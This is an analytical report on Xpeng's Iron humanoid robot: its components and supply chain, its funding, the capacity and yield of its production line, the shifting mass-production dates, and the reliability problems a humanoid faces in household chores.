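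The experience of Xpeng's car staff is still useful. A modern car combines chips, sensors, software and thousands of parts from different companies, and people who have brought one to market have learned to deal with late suppliers and last-minute design changes. Few robotics start-ups could draw on so many people with that experience.

Xpeng can put Iron to work first in its stores, without having to negotiate a sale. The company had 731 stores in 253 cities at the end of September, according to JRJ. It may not be able to place a robot in every one, because some are franchised. *小鹏营收交付双增 盈利仍待规模兑现* (2026), from Beijing Business Today, lists commissions to franchised stores among Xpeng's growing expenses.

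Xpeng's stores are a small market, since putting one robot in each would take only 731. Xpeng is reserving 98% of its output for commercial partners, so it would have to build more than 36,000 robots for the remaining 2% to cover the stores. Song also points out that a robot that helps sell more Xpeng cars earns money for the car business first, which doesn't prove that another company would pay for one.

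### Parts that cars do not have

The rest of the robot has no close equivalent in a car. The table shows the main examples.

| Part | What it does in Iron | Why a car does not need it | Who makes it for Iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact actuators | Move the joints and measure the forces on them | A car has few powered movements and much more space for its motors | Xpeng assembles the joint modules |
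| Precision reducers and screws | Turn fast, weak motor rotation into slow, strong movement | A larger, simpler gearbox is enough to drive the wheels | Suppliers not publicly known |
| Dexterous hands | Hold objects and use tools | The people in the car do the handling | Xpeng develops the hands and puts them together |
| Touch-sensing skin | Detects contact, pressure and slipping | A car is supposed to avoid contact | Xpeng's own design; suppliers not publicly known |
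| Whole-body balance | Keeps the robot upright while it walks and reaches | Four wheels keep a car upright | Xpeng's own control software |

The joints are the most expensive part of the body, according to the TOP institute. The gears inside a joint, called a reducer, make it turn more slowly than its motor. One common type in robots, the harmonic reducer, has a thin, flexible gear inside a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. The motor presses the flexible gear into an oval so that it meets the ring at two opposite points, which move around the ring as the motor turns. If the flexible gear has 100 teeth and the ring has 102, each turn of the motor moves the flexible gear by only two teeth, so the joint turns at 1/50 of the motor's speed.

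Such a reducer fits into a very small space and has almost no play. This matters in an arm because an error of a tenth of a degree at the shoulder moves a hand 60 centimetres away by about a millimetre. That is harmless when Iron points at a car but can be enough to knock over a glass. The thin gear bends with every turn of the motor, so it needs excellent material and machining. Some robot joints instead use screws, which turn the motor's rotation into a straight push. Their finely ground threads have to carry heavy loads.

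Xpeng's arm-joint module is smaller than a can of cola and can sense a turning force of less than 0.03 newton-metres, Zhidongxi reports. That is roughly the turning force of a 10-gram weight hanging 30 centimetres from the joint, and a car's drive motor never needs to detect a force that small.

Xpeng assembles the joint modules and hands on its own line and calibrates the finished robots there, because it thinks these steps need the most precision. The institute says Xpeng keeps this work in-house because joints and software are closely linked, so a company that outsources its joints also gives up some control over how the robot moves. Tesla designs its robot's joints but has suppliers make them. It isn't clear yet which arrangement will work better at high volume.

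At least some industrial robots have joints similar to those in Iron's body, but its hands are harder to develop. Each hand has 375 touch sensors and can perform 33 types of operation, according to Kuai Keji's *小鹏IRON人形机器人配备1:1灵巧手* (2026). He Xiaopeng says that Xpeng had to develop touch, joints, the robot's body, motion control and the VLA model together from the start. One reason is that a change in any of them affects the others. For example, a softer fingertip changes the sensor readings, so the model has to learn a different grip.

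Xpeng's car business helps Iron least with its hands, the part the robot would need most in a home. Xpeng says the hand can already pick up a crisp, take out an egg, write and turn a Rubik's cube. These movements are impressive, but a demonstration doesn't show how often they fail.

If Xpeng counts each sensor in the hands as one touch point, the two hands have 750, about half of the robot's total. The others have to cover the much larger areas of the arms, hips, legs and feet. Besides pressure, Xpeng is working on sensing friction, impact and slipping, so that the robot can tighten its grip before it drops something. The skin also has to stretch over every moving joint without tearing or restricting movement.

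Balance is the only item in the table where cars may help a little. Xpeng's newest car control system coordinates the motors, brakes, steering and suspension, and Monika reports that the company's cars and robots share some control and safety technology. But a parked car doesn't have to balance. When Iron lifts a bag with one arm, its centre of gravity shifts, and its waist, hips and ankles have to compensate within a fraction of a second.

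### Components that could limit output

Frames and shells are unlikely to hold up production, since many Chinese factories can make them. The hands are the most likely bottleneck. The research firm GGII, whose figures the TOP institute cites, counted sales of about 19,200 dexterous hands in China in 2025 and expects 70,200 in 2026. Gu wants to sell tens of thousands of robots in 2027. Even 20,000 robots would need 40,000 hands, more than half of the sales GGII expects in China in 2026.

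Xpeng builds its own hands, so it doesn't have to compete for finished ones, but it still needs the tiny motors, gears and sensors that go into them. Yicai's *人形机器人的寿命短板* reported in July 2026 that the industry still lacked a complete supply chain and that some makers' hands had broken after 50 uses. If Iron's hands wore out anywhere near as quickly, Xpeng would have to use many of the hands it makes as replacements.

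Reducers and screws are the next likely source of delay. The business is still young. Among the Chinese companies that hope to make Tesla's robot joints, Sanhua was still sending samples, and Tuopu earned only 13.59 million yuan from robot actuators in 2025. New precision-gear factories take time to reach consistent quality, and a robot cannot be finished if even one joint is missing. Solid-state batteries could cause a similar delay because few companies have made them in large numbers.

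Magnet supply is a different kind of risk. Small, strong motors usually contain magnets made with neodymium, a rare earth metal, and some of these magnets need small amounts of dysprosium or terbium to stay strong when hot. China makes most of the world's supply of these materials and began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that month that the restrictions were affecting production of Tesla's Optimus robot.

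China's export licensing for magnets is more of an advantage than a threat to Xpeng. A factory in Guangzhou doesn't need an export licence for magnets it buys in China, and the company already buys motors for hundreds of thousands of electric cars a year. Cars compete for the same materials, though, and a shortage or price rise would affect Iron too. If Xpeng built robots abroad with Chinese magnets, it would also face the licence requirement.

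### The cost of software compared with cars

Phoenix Finance's *小鹏人形机器人定价将超30万元* (2026) reports He Xiaopeng's view that an early robot's hardware will have a cost structure close to a car's, but that software makes up about 10% of a car's cost and up to 50% of a robot's. The TOP institute puts software at 10% to 20% of a car's cost.

The difference in software cost is larger than the difference in percentages. If the hardware of a car and of a robot each cost 90,000 yuan, software at 10% of the car's total cost would be 10,000 yuan. Software at 50% of the robot's total cost would be 90,000 yuan, or nine times as much. If software made up 20% of the car's cost, the robot's software would still cost four times as much.

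Because software makes up 50% of the robot's cost, Xpeng can save less through its suppliers. Cutting all hardware prices by a tenth would lower the total cost by only 5%. Most of the cost of software is in developing it, and another copy costs almost nothing, so software's share depends heavily on how many robots Xpeng sells. The software cost per robot would fall quickly with large sales but stay high with small ones.

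### Who pays for Iron

Xpeng spent 2.85 billion yuan on research and development in the third quarter, according to Beijing Business Today. At that pace, the nearly 3 billion yuan for robots in 2026 would be about a quarter of its annual research budget.

In August 2026 the robot business, whose legal name is Dogotix, arranged its first funding round. A third of the money came from Xpeng and its executives, though the round is often described as outside investment. The amounts below are from Caixin's *小鹏机器人业务拟融资9亿美元 投后估值63亿美元* (2026) and Yicai Global.

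| Investor | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| IDG Capital, the lead investor | $300 million |
| Gaorong Ventures | $100 million |
| Tencent | $100 million |
| Alibaba | $100 million |
| Xpeng itself | $200 million |
| Companies controlled by He Xiaopeng and other executives | $100 million |

The $900 million (about 6.1 billion yuan) would cover two years of robot research at the current rate of spending. Xpeng also wants to use it for factories, data collection and sales abroad, so it may not last that long. According to Yu (2026), in *何小鹏回应机器人业务获融资*, IDG and Gaorong said they invested partly because Xpeng can manufacture to car standards and because its robot technology overlaps with its driving technology. When they invested, these advantages had not yet been shown to help the robot.

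The $6.3 billion valuation was nearly 60% of the Xpeng group's market value at the time. Xpeng keeps 82% of the business, or 68.4% if the executives use their rights to buy more shares. He Xiaopeng therefore has a personal stake in how highly investors value Iron, which is a reason for caution about his statements on its prospects. Xpeng's *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction* (2026), the stock-exchange filing on the deal, also mentions redemption rights. These usually let investors ask for their money back under certain conditions, so some of the funding may be less permanent than it appears.

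Everything beyond that has to come from the rest of the group, which is still losing money. Xpeng's third-quarter revenue rose 19.1% from a year earlier to 24.28 billion yuan, but its net loss more than doubled to 870 million yuan. Yicai Global's *Xpeng Gains Despite Widening Loss in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that the loss was 35% smaller than in the previous quarter. Caixin's *新车上市效应显现 小鹏三季度交付和营收双增* (2026) attributes part of the weak result to investment and currency losses. Robot research costs about 750 million yuan in an average quarter, so without it Xpeng would have come close to breaking even.

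Cars account for a smaller share of Xpeng's gross profit than of its revenue. Their gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 13.1%. Services and other business, which includes technology work for Volkswagen, made up 11% of revenue but about 38% of gross profit, judging by the published margins. Selling technology to another carmaker has so far been a better business for Xpeng than building cars, and it may be a better guide to what Iron's software could earn.

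Xpeng had 45.4 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. That would cover about 15 years of robot research at the present rate, but the company has other expenses, including new car models and a price war in China. A poor year for car sales probably wouldn't stop Iron from going into production, but it could slow the years of work on hands and touch needed for a household robot.

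## What production from January 2027 would mean in numbers

Xpeng announced its robot factory in February 2026. The site covers about 110,000 square metres in the Tianhe district of Guangzhou, and its first phase consists mainly of workshops for building Iron, according to Yole Group's *XPENG officially establishes full-chain mass production base for Humanoid Robots*. The plan covers every stage from research and pilot production to large-scale manufacturing, according to eWeek's *China’s XPENG Plans Humanoid Robot Mass Production by 2026* (2026). Xpeng trains the robot in a separate 50,000-square-metre data factory.

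On 8 September, a little over six months after the announcement, Xpeng opened an automated production line for humanoids in Guangzhou. Most makers still build such robots in small batches and partly by hand, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). DoNews attributes this to small orders and changing designs, which meant that a company that automated early risked having to rebuild its line repeatedly. Xpeng is betting that Iron's body will now stay much the same and that it can sell enough robots to keep the line busy.

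### From joint to finished robot

The line is automated from parts assembly through final assembly and has no hoists or conveyor belt, according to Kuai Keji's *全球第一条！小鹏人形机器人自动化产线启用* (2026). Business Today's *A factory run by robots?* (2026) reports that robots do some of the assembly themselves.

Xpeng first puts together the joint modules and hands itself, then joins them to the skeleton, battery, processors and outer skin in final assembly. Calibration then compares the angle each joint's sensor measures with the true angle and stores the difference as a correction. Without these corrections, small errors in dozens of joints would add up, and the hand could miss a door handle. After more than 1,000 tests, the finished robot walks off the line. The walk is good publicity and also a useful check, because the legs, battery, sensors and balance software all have to work together.

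Xpeng says it has automated more than 80% of the line's core processes. Humanoid.guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* noted that the company did not say which assembly or test steps the figure covers. By November, Gasgoo was describing the line as fully automated, which goes further than Xpeng's figure.

The remaining steps could matter more than the 80%. If fitting the soft skin took a worker 30 minutes, Xpeng would need 12 workers fitting skins at once to keep up with a line that finishes a robot every two and a half minutes. A few slow manual jobs can therefore limit the output of an otherwise fast line or make it much more expensive to run.

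### An open line is not yet mass production

Like Live Science, DoNews' *9527号IRON* (2026) treated the September opening as the start of mass production, calling the robot that walked off the line the first mass-produced unit. He Xiaopeng had numbered it 9527 as a joke, after the number given to a lowly servant in a 1993 Hong Kong comedy, so the number is not a production count.

Four milestones are easy to confuse here:

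| Milestone | Date | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Line opened | 8 September 2026 | Xpeng has the equipment |
| First robot completed | 8 September 2026 | The equipment can produce one working robot |
| Hardware mass production | Planned for January 2027 | Xpeng builds robot bodies regularly |
| Steady output | No date | Xpeng builds a predictable number every month, at consistent quality |

Song makes a similar distinction and adds shipments, which can be lower than production because a factory may build thousands of robots that nobody takes.

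The first robot may not have been the version that Xpeng will build in January. Kuai Keji reported that it was 178 cm tall and weighed 70 kg, while the production version that Xpeng presented in November is 170 cm tall and weighs 62 kg. Kuai Keji may have repeated the specifications of an older Iron. But if its figures were right, Xpeng shortened the robot by 8 cm after opening the line, and would have had to adjust tools, parts and calibration in the weeks before mass production.

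### One robot every 150 seconds

Xpeng gave no cycle time or rated capacity in September. *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026) has the only published figure for the line's speed. It reports that Xpeng built the line to finish one robot every two and a half minutes at full capacity. Faisal writes for a small technology site, and the figure is a design goal, not a measured result, but it shows how large a factory Xpeng has in mind.

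| Period at one robot every 150 seconds | Robots |
|---|---|
| One hour | 24 |
| One eight-hour shift | 192 |
| 250 days with one shift | 48,000 |
| 250 days with two shifts | 96,000 |
| A full year without any stop | about 210,000 |

No factory runs a whole year without stopping, so the last row is only a theoretical limit. The 48,000 figure is more useful, although it also assumes that the line never waits for a part or stops for a repair.

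Cycle time is also much shorter than the time needed to build one robot. A car plant can finish a car every minute even though each car spends many hours in the plant, because hundreds of cars are on the line at once. The same would apply to Iron. If each robot went through 1,000 final tests of ten seconds each, one after another, testing alone would take almost three hours per robot. At one finished robot every 150 seconds, about 67 robots would be in testing at any time. Xpeng can reduce that number by running many tests at once on each robot, but it still needs many test stations and space for robots that fail.

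### Setting the capacity against the targets

Xpeng's most specific volume target is more than 1,000 robots a month. In July 2026, the company told Ren that it expected to reach that rate by the end of the year. At its full design speed, the line would finish 1,000 robots in about 42 hours, or a little over five shifts. With one shift each working day, Xpeng would need to make 48 robots a shift, or one every ten minutes, which is a quarter of the line's design speed.

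Making 1,000 robots a month would not be enough for Gu's goal of selling tens of thousands in 2027, since it would produce only 12,000 in the year. To sell even 20,000, Xpeng would have to average almost 1,700 a month from January, including the first weeks of production and the Lunar New Year holiday in February, when Chinese factories usually close.

DoNews reports a higher planned output for 2027, several thousand robots a month. That fits both Gu's goal and the design speed, since 48,000 a year is 4,000 a month. If output grew by the same amount each month, from about 330 in January to 4,000 in December, Xpeng would build 26,000 robots in the year. If it took until June to reach 1,000 a month and then stayed there, the total would be 9,500. Gu's goal is therefore possible in theory, but meeting it would take most of the line's single-shift capacity by the end of its first year. Xpeng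 would also need buyers for all those robots, and He Xiaopeng thinks the whole world market may be only tens of thousands.

The target for 2030 is less clear. According to Ren, He Xiaopeng said in November 2025 that Xpeng expected to sell one million robots by 2030, which most naturally means a cumulative total. Electrek's *XPeng starts IRON humanoid robot production as Tesla Optimus stalls* (2026) reports a goal of a million a year by 2030. Humanoid.guide repeats the yearly figure but credits Electrek, so it is not independent confirmation. Ren's version is safer to use because it is the smaller claim.

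Both versions require extraordinary growth. Suppose that Xpeng builds 25,000 robots in 2027. To reach a total of one million by the end of 2030, it would have to triple its output every year:

- 25,000 in 2027
- 75,000 in 2028
- 225,000 in 2029
- 675,000 in 2030

If the goal is a cumulative total of one million robots, two thirds of them would be made in the final year. If it is one million in 2030 alone, output would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year. The two readings therefore differ more in the number of factories needed than in the growth rate.

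Xpeng would need about seven lines like the present one, each running two shifts at full speed, to build 675,000 robots in a year, and more than ten to build a million. A million robots would also be more than twice the number of cars Xpeng expects to deliver in 2026. Xpeng says it designed the factory to expand quickly, but it has announced nothing close to that scale.

On the tripling path, Xpeng would produce 100,000 robots by the end of 2028, the top of the range He Xiaopeng gave in November 2026. At the lower end of that range, tens of thousands, reaching a million by 2030 would require output to grow more than tenfold within two years.

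### How small faults multiply

A factory's output depends on both its speed and its first-pass yield, the share of robots that leave the line without needing rework. A high yield is harder to achieve for a humanoid than for simpler machines because so many parts have to work at the same time.

Suppose that each of Iron's 76 degrees of freedom is one joint, and that a robot passes only if all of its joints pass. If 99% of joints are good, the chance that two joints are both good is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. The chance that all 76 are good is 0.99⁷⁶, or about 47%, so more than half of the robots would have at least one bad joint and fail.

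| Share of joints that pass | Robots with all 76 joints good | Good robots in a shift of 192 | Robots needing rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 47% | 89 | 103 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 178 | 14 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 191 | 1 |

If a technician needs two hours to find and replace a bad joint, 103 failures would keep about 26 technicians busy for the whole shift, while 14 failures would need only four. At the lower yield, Xpeng would need a repair workshop next to its automated line, and skilled staff would be hard to find because the industry is new.

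This calculation assumes that faults are independent, so one bad joint in a robot doesn't make another more likely. Real faults often come in groups. One badly machined batch of gears might put ten faulty joints into each affected robot. If 1% of joints were still bad overall, only about 8% of robots would then fail, although each would need much more work. The table illustrates how quickly small faults add up, but it is not a forecast for Iron. It also covers only the joints, not parts such as the skin, cameras, wiring and battery.

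Xpeng can raise the share of good robots by testing each joint before installing it. If 1% of joints are faulty and the test catches nine in ten of them, only about 0.1% of the joints reaching final assembly are faulty, and the share of good robots rises from 47% to 93%. This is a strong reason for Xpeng to assemble the joint modules itself. Throwing away a bad joint on a workbench is also much cheaper than cutting it out of a finished, soft-skinned robot.

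### How the start date moved

Xpeng has kept to roughly the same date for well over a year. The table shows the main statements.

| When Xpeng said it | Start of mass production |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | In 2026 |
| 5 November 2025 | By the end of 2026 |
| 23 April 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 10 June 2026 | After a 200-day sprint, which would end on 27 December |
| 8 September 2026 | By the end of 2026 |
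| 12 October 2026 | By the end of 2026 |
| 16 November 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| 25 November 2026 | January 2027 |

The first date comes from Newsgd's *XPeng's AI humanoid robot aiming for mass production in 2026*. Monika reported the November 2025 promise, and Gu gave the fourth quarter as the date in an interview with Reuters before the Beijing motor show.

The 200-day sprint comes from the memo in which He Xiaopeng took over the robotics unit. Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng Issues Internal Memo* (2026) reports that he compared the unit's position with Xpeng's eight years earlier, just before the company launched its first car, the G3. Two weeks before the memo, nearly 1,000 employees from departments including cars, manufacturing and testing had attended a meeting to prepare for robot production. The unit had just lost its senior director for product planning, Shi Xiaoxin. According to Chen, an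 Xpeng representative said Iron was "moving forward as planned".

He Xiaopeng was still promising mass production by the end of the year at an event in Paris on 12 October, according to TechNode's *XPENG plans humanoid robot deliveries in 2027 and European rollout* (2026). Five weeks later, on the company's earnings call, he moved the start to 1 January, and at AI Day the date became January, with no day specified. Modern Robotics & A.I. was among the few outlets to point out the change.

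The delay is therefore between one day and one month if measured from the end of December, and at most four months if measured from the start of Gu's fourth quarter. That is short for a new kind of product on a new kind of production line, and it gives little reason to doubt that Xpeng will start building robots in January or soon after.

The delay in volume is more serious. In July Xpeng expected to be making more than 1,000 robots a month by the end of 2026, but it now plans only to begin mass production in January 2027. If it reaches 1,000 a month in June 2027, it will be about half a year late, even though the official start moved by only a few weeks. The January date also covers only the robot's body, so Xpeng could meet it before finishing the software for most of Iron's future jobs.

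Xpeng's robotaxi shows how far a first unit can be from regular output. *Xpeng AI Day XXXX*, a summary posted on the Motley Fool's investor forum after the 2025 AI Day, said that trial operation should start in 2026. Xpeng rolled out the first robotaxi that year, and S&P Global's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou* reported that pilot service was due to follow within the year. The car was called mass-produced from the start, much like Iron number 9527, but in April Gu expected Xpeng to build only hundreds to thousands of robotaxis over the following 12 to 18 months.

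The flying car has taken longer. Xpeng had planned to deliver the first ones in 2026, but in April Gu told Reuters that large-scale production would start in 2027. The company already had more than 7,000 orders but was still working on approval from China's aviation authorities. In late November, Wang (2026), in *2026小鹏科技日启幕*, reported that certification of its crewed aircraft had entered the last stage. The comparison is not exact, because Iron needs no aviation licence to work in a showroom. Still, Xpeng's record suggests that the date of a first unit is easier to predict than the date of the ten-thousandth.

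### Figures that would settle the question

The trial in Xpeng's own stores will provide little evidence about production. At the design speed, the line would build one robot for each of the company's 731 stores in less than four shifts, and Xpeng plans to start with selected stores only. It could supply the trial even if the line ran badly, or even build the robots largely by hand.

Monthly output would be more informative than a running total, which keeps growing even when output falls. The Chinese robot maker AGIBOT (2025), for example, announced its 5,000th robot in December 2025, but that total does not show how many it was making each month. Xpeng already publishes its car deliveries every month and could do the same for robots. Three months in a row above 1,000 robots would show that the line works and that suppliers can keep up.

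Keeping the body design unchanged would help Xpeng reach such a rate, but Faisal writes that the company plans to deliver a next-generation humanoid in the second half of the year. This may be a misunderstanding, since other reports give the same period for Iron's global rollout. If Faisal is right, Xpeng would have to retool its production line only months after starting it, just when output should be rising fastest.

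Output figures should come with first-pass yield, the share of robots that need no repairs before leaving the factory. If Xpeng builds 1,000 robots a month and half need repairs first, that isn't mass production. Companies rarely publish yield, so outsiders may have to estimate it from the production cost per robot or from how quickly monthly output rises.

The last figure is how many hours a robot works between failures. DoNews lists it, along with repair time and cost, among the measures that matter once robots reach customers. If Xpeng ran one Iron for ten hours a day in each of its 731 stores and each robot failed every 100 hours on average, the company would have about 73 breakdowns a day. With 1,000 hours between failures, it would have about seven.

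Reaching 1,000 hours is harder than it sounds because the robot has so many joints. If any one of 76 joints can stop the robot, and each is equally likely to fail at any time, a joint has to run for an average of 76,000 hours between failures, or almost nine years of continuous work. Xpeng's earlier factory trial failed partly because of the cost of repairs and replacements. A guide robot that mostly walks and points will strain its joints less than a robot that drives screws all day. A household robot that lifts pans and laundry baskets would strain them more than a guide would, and it would have no technician nearby.

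## Whether a humanoid can do housework unattended

A robot does housework unattended when it finishes the job with nobody there to help and no remote operator controlling it. Iron won't have to meet that standard in its first job, because Xpeng's staff will be nearby. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that He Xiaopeng chose guiding and showroom work because the demand is clear and the setting is controlled. A home is harder to control because it has no staff and the family moves things around every day.

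### Why a home is harder than a showroom

Xpeng's engineers can prepare Iron for a showroom before it opens, and the cars mostly stay where they are. Iron can also map a home by walking through it once, but the map mainly records the positions of walls and furniture. The robot would still have to learn details that can differ between flats with the same floor plan, such as which drawer is for tea towels and whether the shirt on the chair is clean. Live Science describes this disorder as one of the biggest problems in robotics because AI systems struggle to move around and handle objects outside controlled conditions.

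Many household objects are also harder to handle because they change shape. A robot can describe where a mug is with six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. A towel has no fixed shape, so engineers who simulate cloth often treat it as a grid of points. Even a coarse grid of 20 by 20 has 400 points, or 1,200 numbers at three for each point, and most of them change when the robot pulls one corner. Food also changes shape, often permanently, so a robot that cuts a tomato badly can't undo the mistake.

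Mistakes are also more serious in housework than in talking to visitors. A visitor can repeat a question that Iron misunderstands, but a wool jumper that it puts in a hot wash is ruined, and the owner may not find out for two hours.

### Folding one shirt

Xpeng's staff have said the robots will one day fold laundry, which is a good example because it looks simple. The table divides the job into 20 steps for a single shirt, though another engineer might count 12 or 40.

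| Stage | Steps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Find the basket, walk to it, clear a space on the table | The table is full of someone's homework |
| Separate | Choose a shirt, grip it, lift it free | A sock comes up with it |
| Recognise | Identify the garment, find the collar, turn it the right way out | A sleeve hides the collar |
| Lay flat | Lower it, spread the sleeves, smooth the cloth | The back stays bunched up underneath |
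| Fold | Fold in the left side, then the right, fold up the bottom, check the result | The fingers grip two layers instead of one |
| Put away | Pick up the folded shirt, carry it, open the right drawer, put it in | The shirt unfolds on the way |

Suppose that folding a shirt takes 20 steps, that the robot gets each step right 95% of the time, and that one failure spoils the shirt. The chances multiply, so the robot would fold only about 36% of shirts properly (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, that would rise to 82%.

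A basket of 15 shirts would take the robot 300 steps. If it got each step right 99% of the time, it would spoil two or three shirts in an average basket and finish only about 5% of baskets without a mistake. To finish nine baskets out of ten without a mistake, it could make no more than one error in roughly 2,850 steps.

Short videos are therefore weak evidence that a humanoid can do housework. A clip of a robot making a neat fold may show only one of the 20 steps, and the company chooses which attempt to publish.

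### Catching a mistake and trying again

The calculation above is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every error as final. People folding laundry often make small errors that they notice and fix, such as dropping a sleeve.

A robot can also retry a failed step if it detects the error. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the robot detects a share *d* of its failures, one retry raises the chance of completing a step to *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*. With *p* at 95% and *d* at 80%, that chance is 98.8%, and the robot completes 20 such steps in a row 79% of the time.

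| Success at each step | No retries | Robot detects half its errors | Robot detects 80% | Robot detects all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 79% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% | 99.8% |

Detecting errors therefore helps almost as much as avoiding them. A fairly clumsy robot that catches 80% of its mistakes finishes nearly as many shirts as a much more skilful one that catches none. Repeating steps adds little time, since the clumsy robot would repeat less than one step per shirt on average.

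Retrying helps less when the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first. If the cameras cannot make out a clear glass against a white worktop, looking again from the same place won't help. Retrying also can't undo some errors, such as breaking a dish. A robot that empties a dishwasher of 40 items a day and breaks one item in a thousand would break about 15 a year.

Detecting an error can also be harder than correcting it. Two layers of cotton look much like one but feel thicker between the fingers. A robot without a good sense of touch may not detect that it has grasped two layers instead of one until the whole shirt moves.

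When a retry fails, the robot should stop and ask for help, so how often it asks matters as much to a family as how many shirts it folds. DoNews lists the task success rate, the rate of human takeovers and the fault recovery time among the questions still to be resolved before real deliveries.

### What Iron's hands have done in public

Iron's hand is about the size of an adult man's. According to Kuai Keji, He Xiaopeng's reason for copying the human hand so closely is that people make tools to fit their own hands, so a robot needs the same shape and agility to use them. The production hand has one fewer degree of freedom than the prototype's.

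Kuai Keji sorts the hand's 33 types of operation into five groups: grasping, fine assembly, moving an object within the hand, soft interaction and using tools. Phoenix Technology's *小鹏IRON无需人工遥控完成随机问答* (2026) names eight of the movements: pinching, turning, flicking, rubbing, twisting, pushing, inserting and fastening. Neither report lists all 33.

Many of these movements occur in housework. A robot could pinch a hem to pick it up, twist open a jar and fasten a shirt button. But Xpeng is counting kinds of movement, not jobs. Folding a shirt may need only a few of them, and the difficulty is in deciding where to pinch and in what order, and in judging whether the last fold worked. Iron's newest functions also still work only one at a time.

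The public has seen much less than 33. Zhidongxi reported that Iron picked up a microphone to introduce itself at AI Day, and Kuai Keji says the demonstration included a Rubik's cube. At the Guangzhou Auto Show two days later, Iron shook hands with visitors, according to Phoenix Technology's *IRON不只会走猫步，现在还替何小鹏讲发布会* (2026). It also gave high-fives and posed for photographs, according to a post by the car blog Chequan Neican (2026).

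The cube is the most impressive of these because the fingers have to hold one part still while they turn another, but it is a stiff object that always has the same size and shape. OpenAI had a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube in 2019, and no household robot followed from that work. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* reported that the hand succeeded 60% of the time when the cube needed 15 turns and 20% of the time when it needed 26. That is roughly 94% to 97% for each turn, so the reliability calculation for the imaginary shirts also applies to real robot hands.

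Xpeng has not shown Iron doing household chores. The reports from AI Day and the motor show describe no folding, wiping, tidying or cooking, and give no success rate for any task Iron does with its hands. By early December, Modern Robotics & A.I. had seen no independent tests of Xpeng's figures.

Phoenix Technology reports that key parts such as the legs and hands went through more than ten million tests. If Xpeng means ten million movements of a single hand, that would cover 5,000 grips a day for more than five years, which would be very good for a robot hand. The figure would be much less impressive if it were a total across many parts and robots.

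He Xiaopeng has been fairly open about these limits. At AI Day, he admitted that the hand's abilities are still at an early stage, Gasgoo reported. A year earlier, Xpeng did not consider the technology mature enough to guarantee safety in general household chores, according to RoboHorizon's *XPeng's IRON Robot* (2025).

He Xiaopeng considers touch the main technical problem left. Zhidongxi reports that Iron's touch system has a spatial resolution of one millimetre at its finest, but the 375 sensors in each hand can hardly provide that everywhere. If each sensor measures one point, 375 points a millimetre apart cover less than four square centimetres, or about two fingertips. The rest of the hand would have much coarser sensing.

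### What Xpeng trains the robot on

Xpeng's data factory covers more than 250 scenarios across 15 job types, an average of about 17 per type. Xpeng hasn't published the list, but a scenario might be greeting a customer at the door or handing someone a bottle of water.

The Chinese word for the 15 categories, *gangwei*, means a post in a workplace, so most of the scenarios probably come from shops, offices and factories, and at most a minority involve housework. Some skills could still carry over to homes, since learning to pick up bottles in a shop would also help a robot clear a kitchen table.

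The number of scenarios also doesn't show how many examples Xpeng has recorded of each. The 250 scenarios would give the model 2,500 recordings, which is very little, if there were ten examples of each, and 2.5 million if there were 10,000.

Xpeng is more specific about how Iron learned to walk. It learned from several hundred million frames of human movement, according to Phoenix Technology. At 30 frames a second, 300 million frames would be almost 2,800 hours. Such recordings suit walking because limb positions contain most of what a robot has to copy. They are less useful for hands because they don't show how hard someone is gripping, and two people can hold an egg in the same pose while one is crushing it.

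Xpeng said in its September release that it also expects Iron to keep learning in everyday use. During 2027 that use will be mostly in showrooms, so the robots will collect many examples of people asking about cars and very few of household tasks such as doing laundry. Zhidongxi reports that Iron reviews its work at the end of the day and writes a report. This could help engineers find the tasks it fails at, if it recognises its failures.

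Outside developers may supply some of the skills Iron lacks. Xpeng plans to open a platform where they can build and sell skills for the robot, so another company could write one for folding towels. That company would still need recordings of towels being folded, and its skill would still have to work with Iron's existing hands.

### Robots in homes they had not seen

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI models for robots, published *π0.5*, which tested a vision-language-action (VLA) model in three homes that were not in the training data. The robot had a wheeled base and two arms with two-finger grippers. It carried out tasks such as putting dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and objects in a drawer. Some of the cleaning jobs took 10 to 15 minutes.

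The company had only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing household tasks, collected in about 100 homes. It supplemented these with other material, including recordings from different kinds of robots, captioned pictures from the web, and spoken instructions from people guiding a robot through a task. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than the household recordings.

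The researchers also varied the number of homes in the training data. The robot did poorly in a new home when the data covered only a few, but with about 100 it did roughly as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes themselves. This suggests that the variety of places in the data matters a great deal. A 50,000-square-metre building has room for many model kitchens, but one team furnishes all of them, so Xpeng may need to record in real homes too.

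The robot was not reliable enough to leave alone. Physical Intelligence reports that the robot could not manage some unfamiliar drawer handles, could not see some spills because its arm blocked the cameras, and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times. The scores in the main tests also gave credit for partly completed jobs, which a family would still have to finish.

In November 2025 the company published *A VLA That Learns From Experience*, on making robots more reliable. It started with a model trained on demonstrations, then let the robot practise. When the robot got into trouble, a person took over by remote control and showed it how to recover. A second model learned to estimate how close the robot was to finishing the task, so that training could favour actions that made progress over those that didn't.

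On the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the amount of work the robot finished in a given time and roughly halved its failures. Success rates rose above 90% on most tasks, but not on folding a varied pile of laundry. The robot also worked for more than two hours without interruption in an unfamiliar home, folding clothes it had not seen before.

A year before Xpeng's AI Day, a robot with simpler hands than Iron's was already folding strangers' clothes for hours at a time, which is good evidence for Gu's side of the argument. Much of the improvement came from teaching the robot to recover from mistakes, which also supports the point about retries. But the robot stood at a table and did one job. It didn't fetch the basket or put the shirts in a drawer, and it didn't have to balance on two legs.

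### Simulated chores and a contest for robot hands

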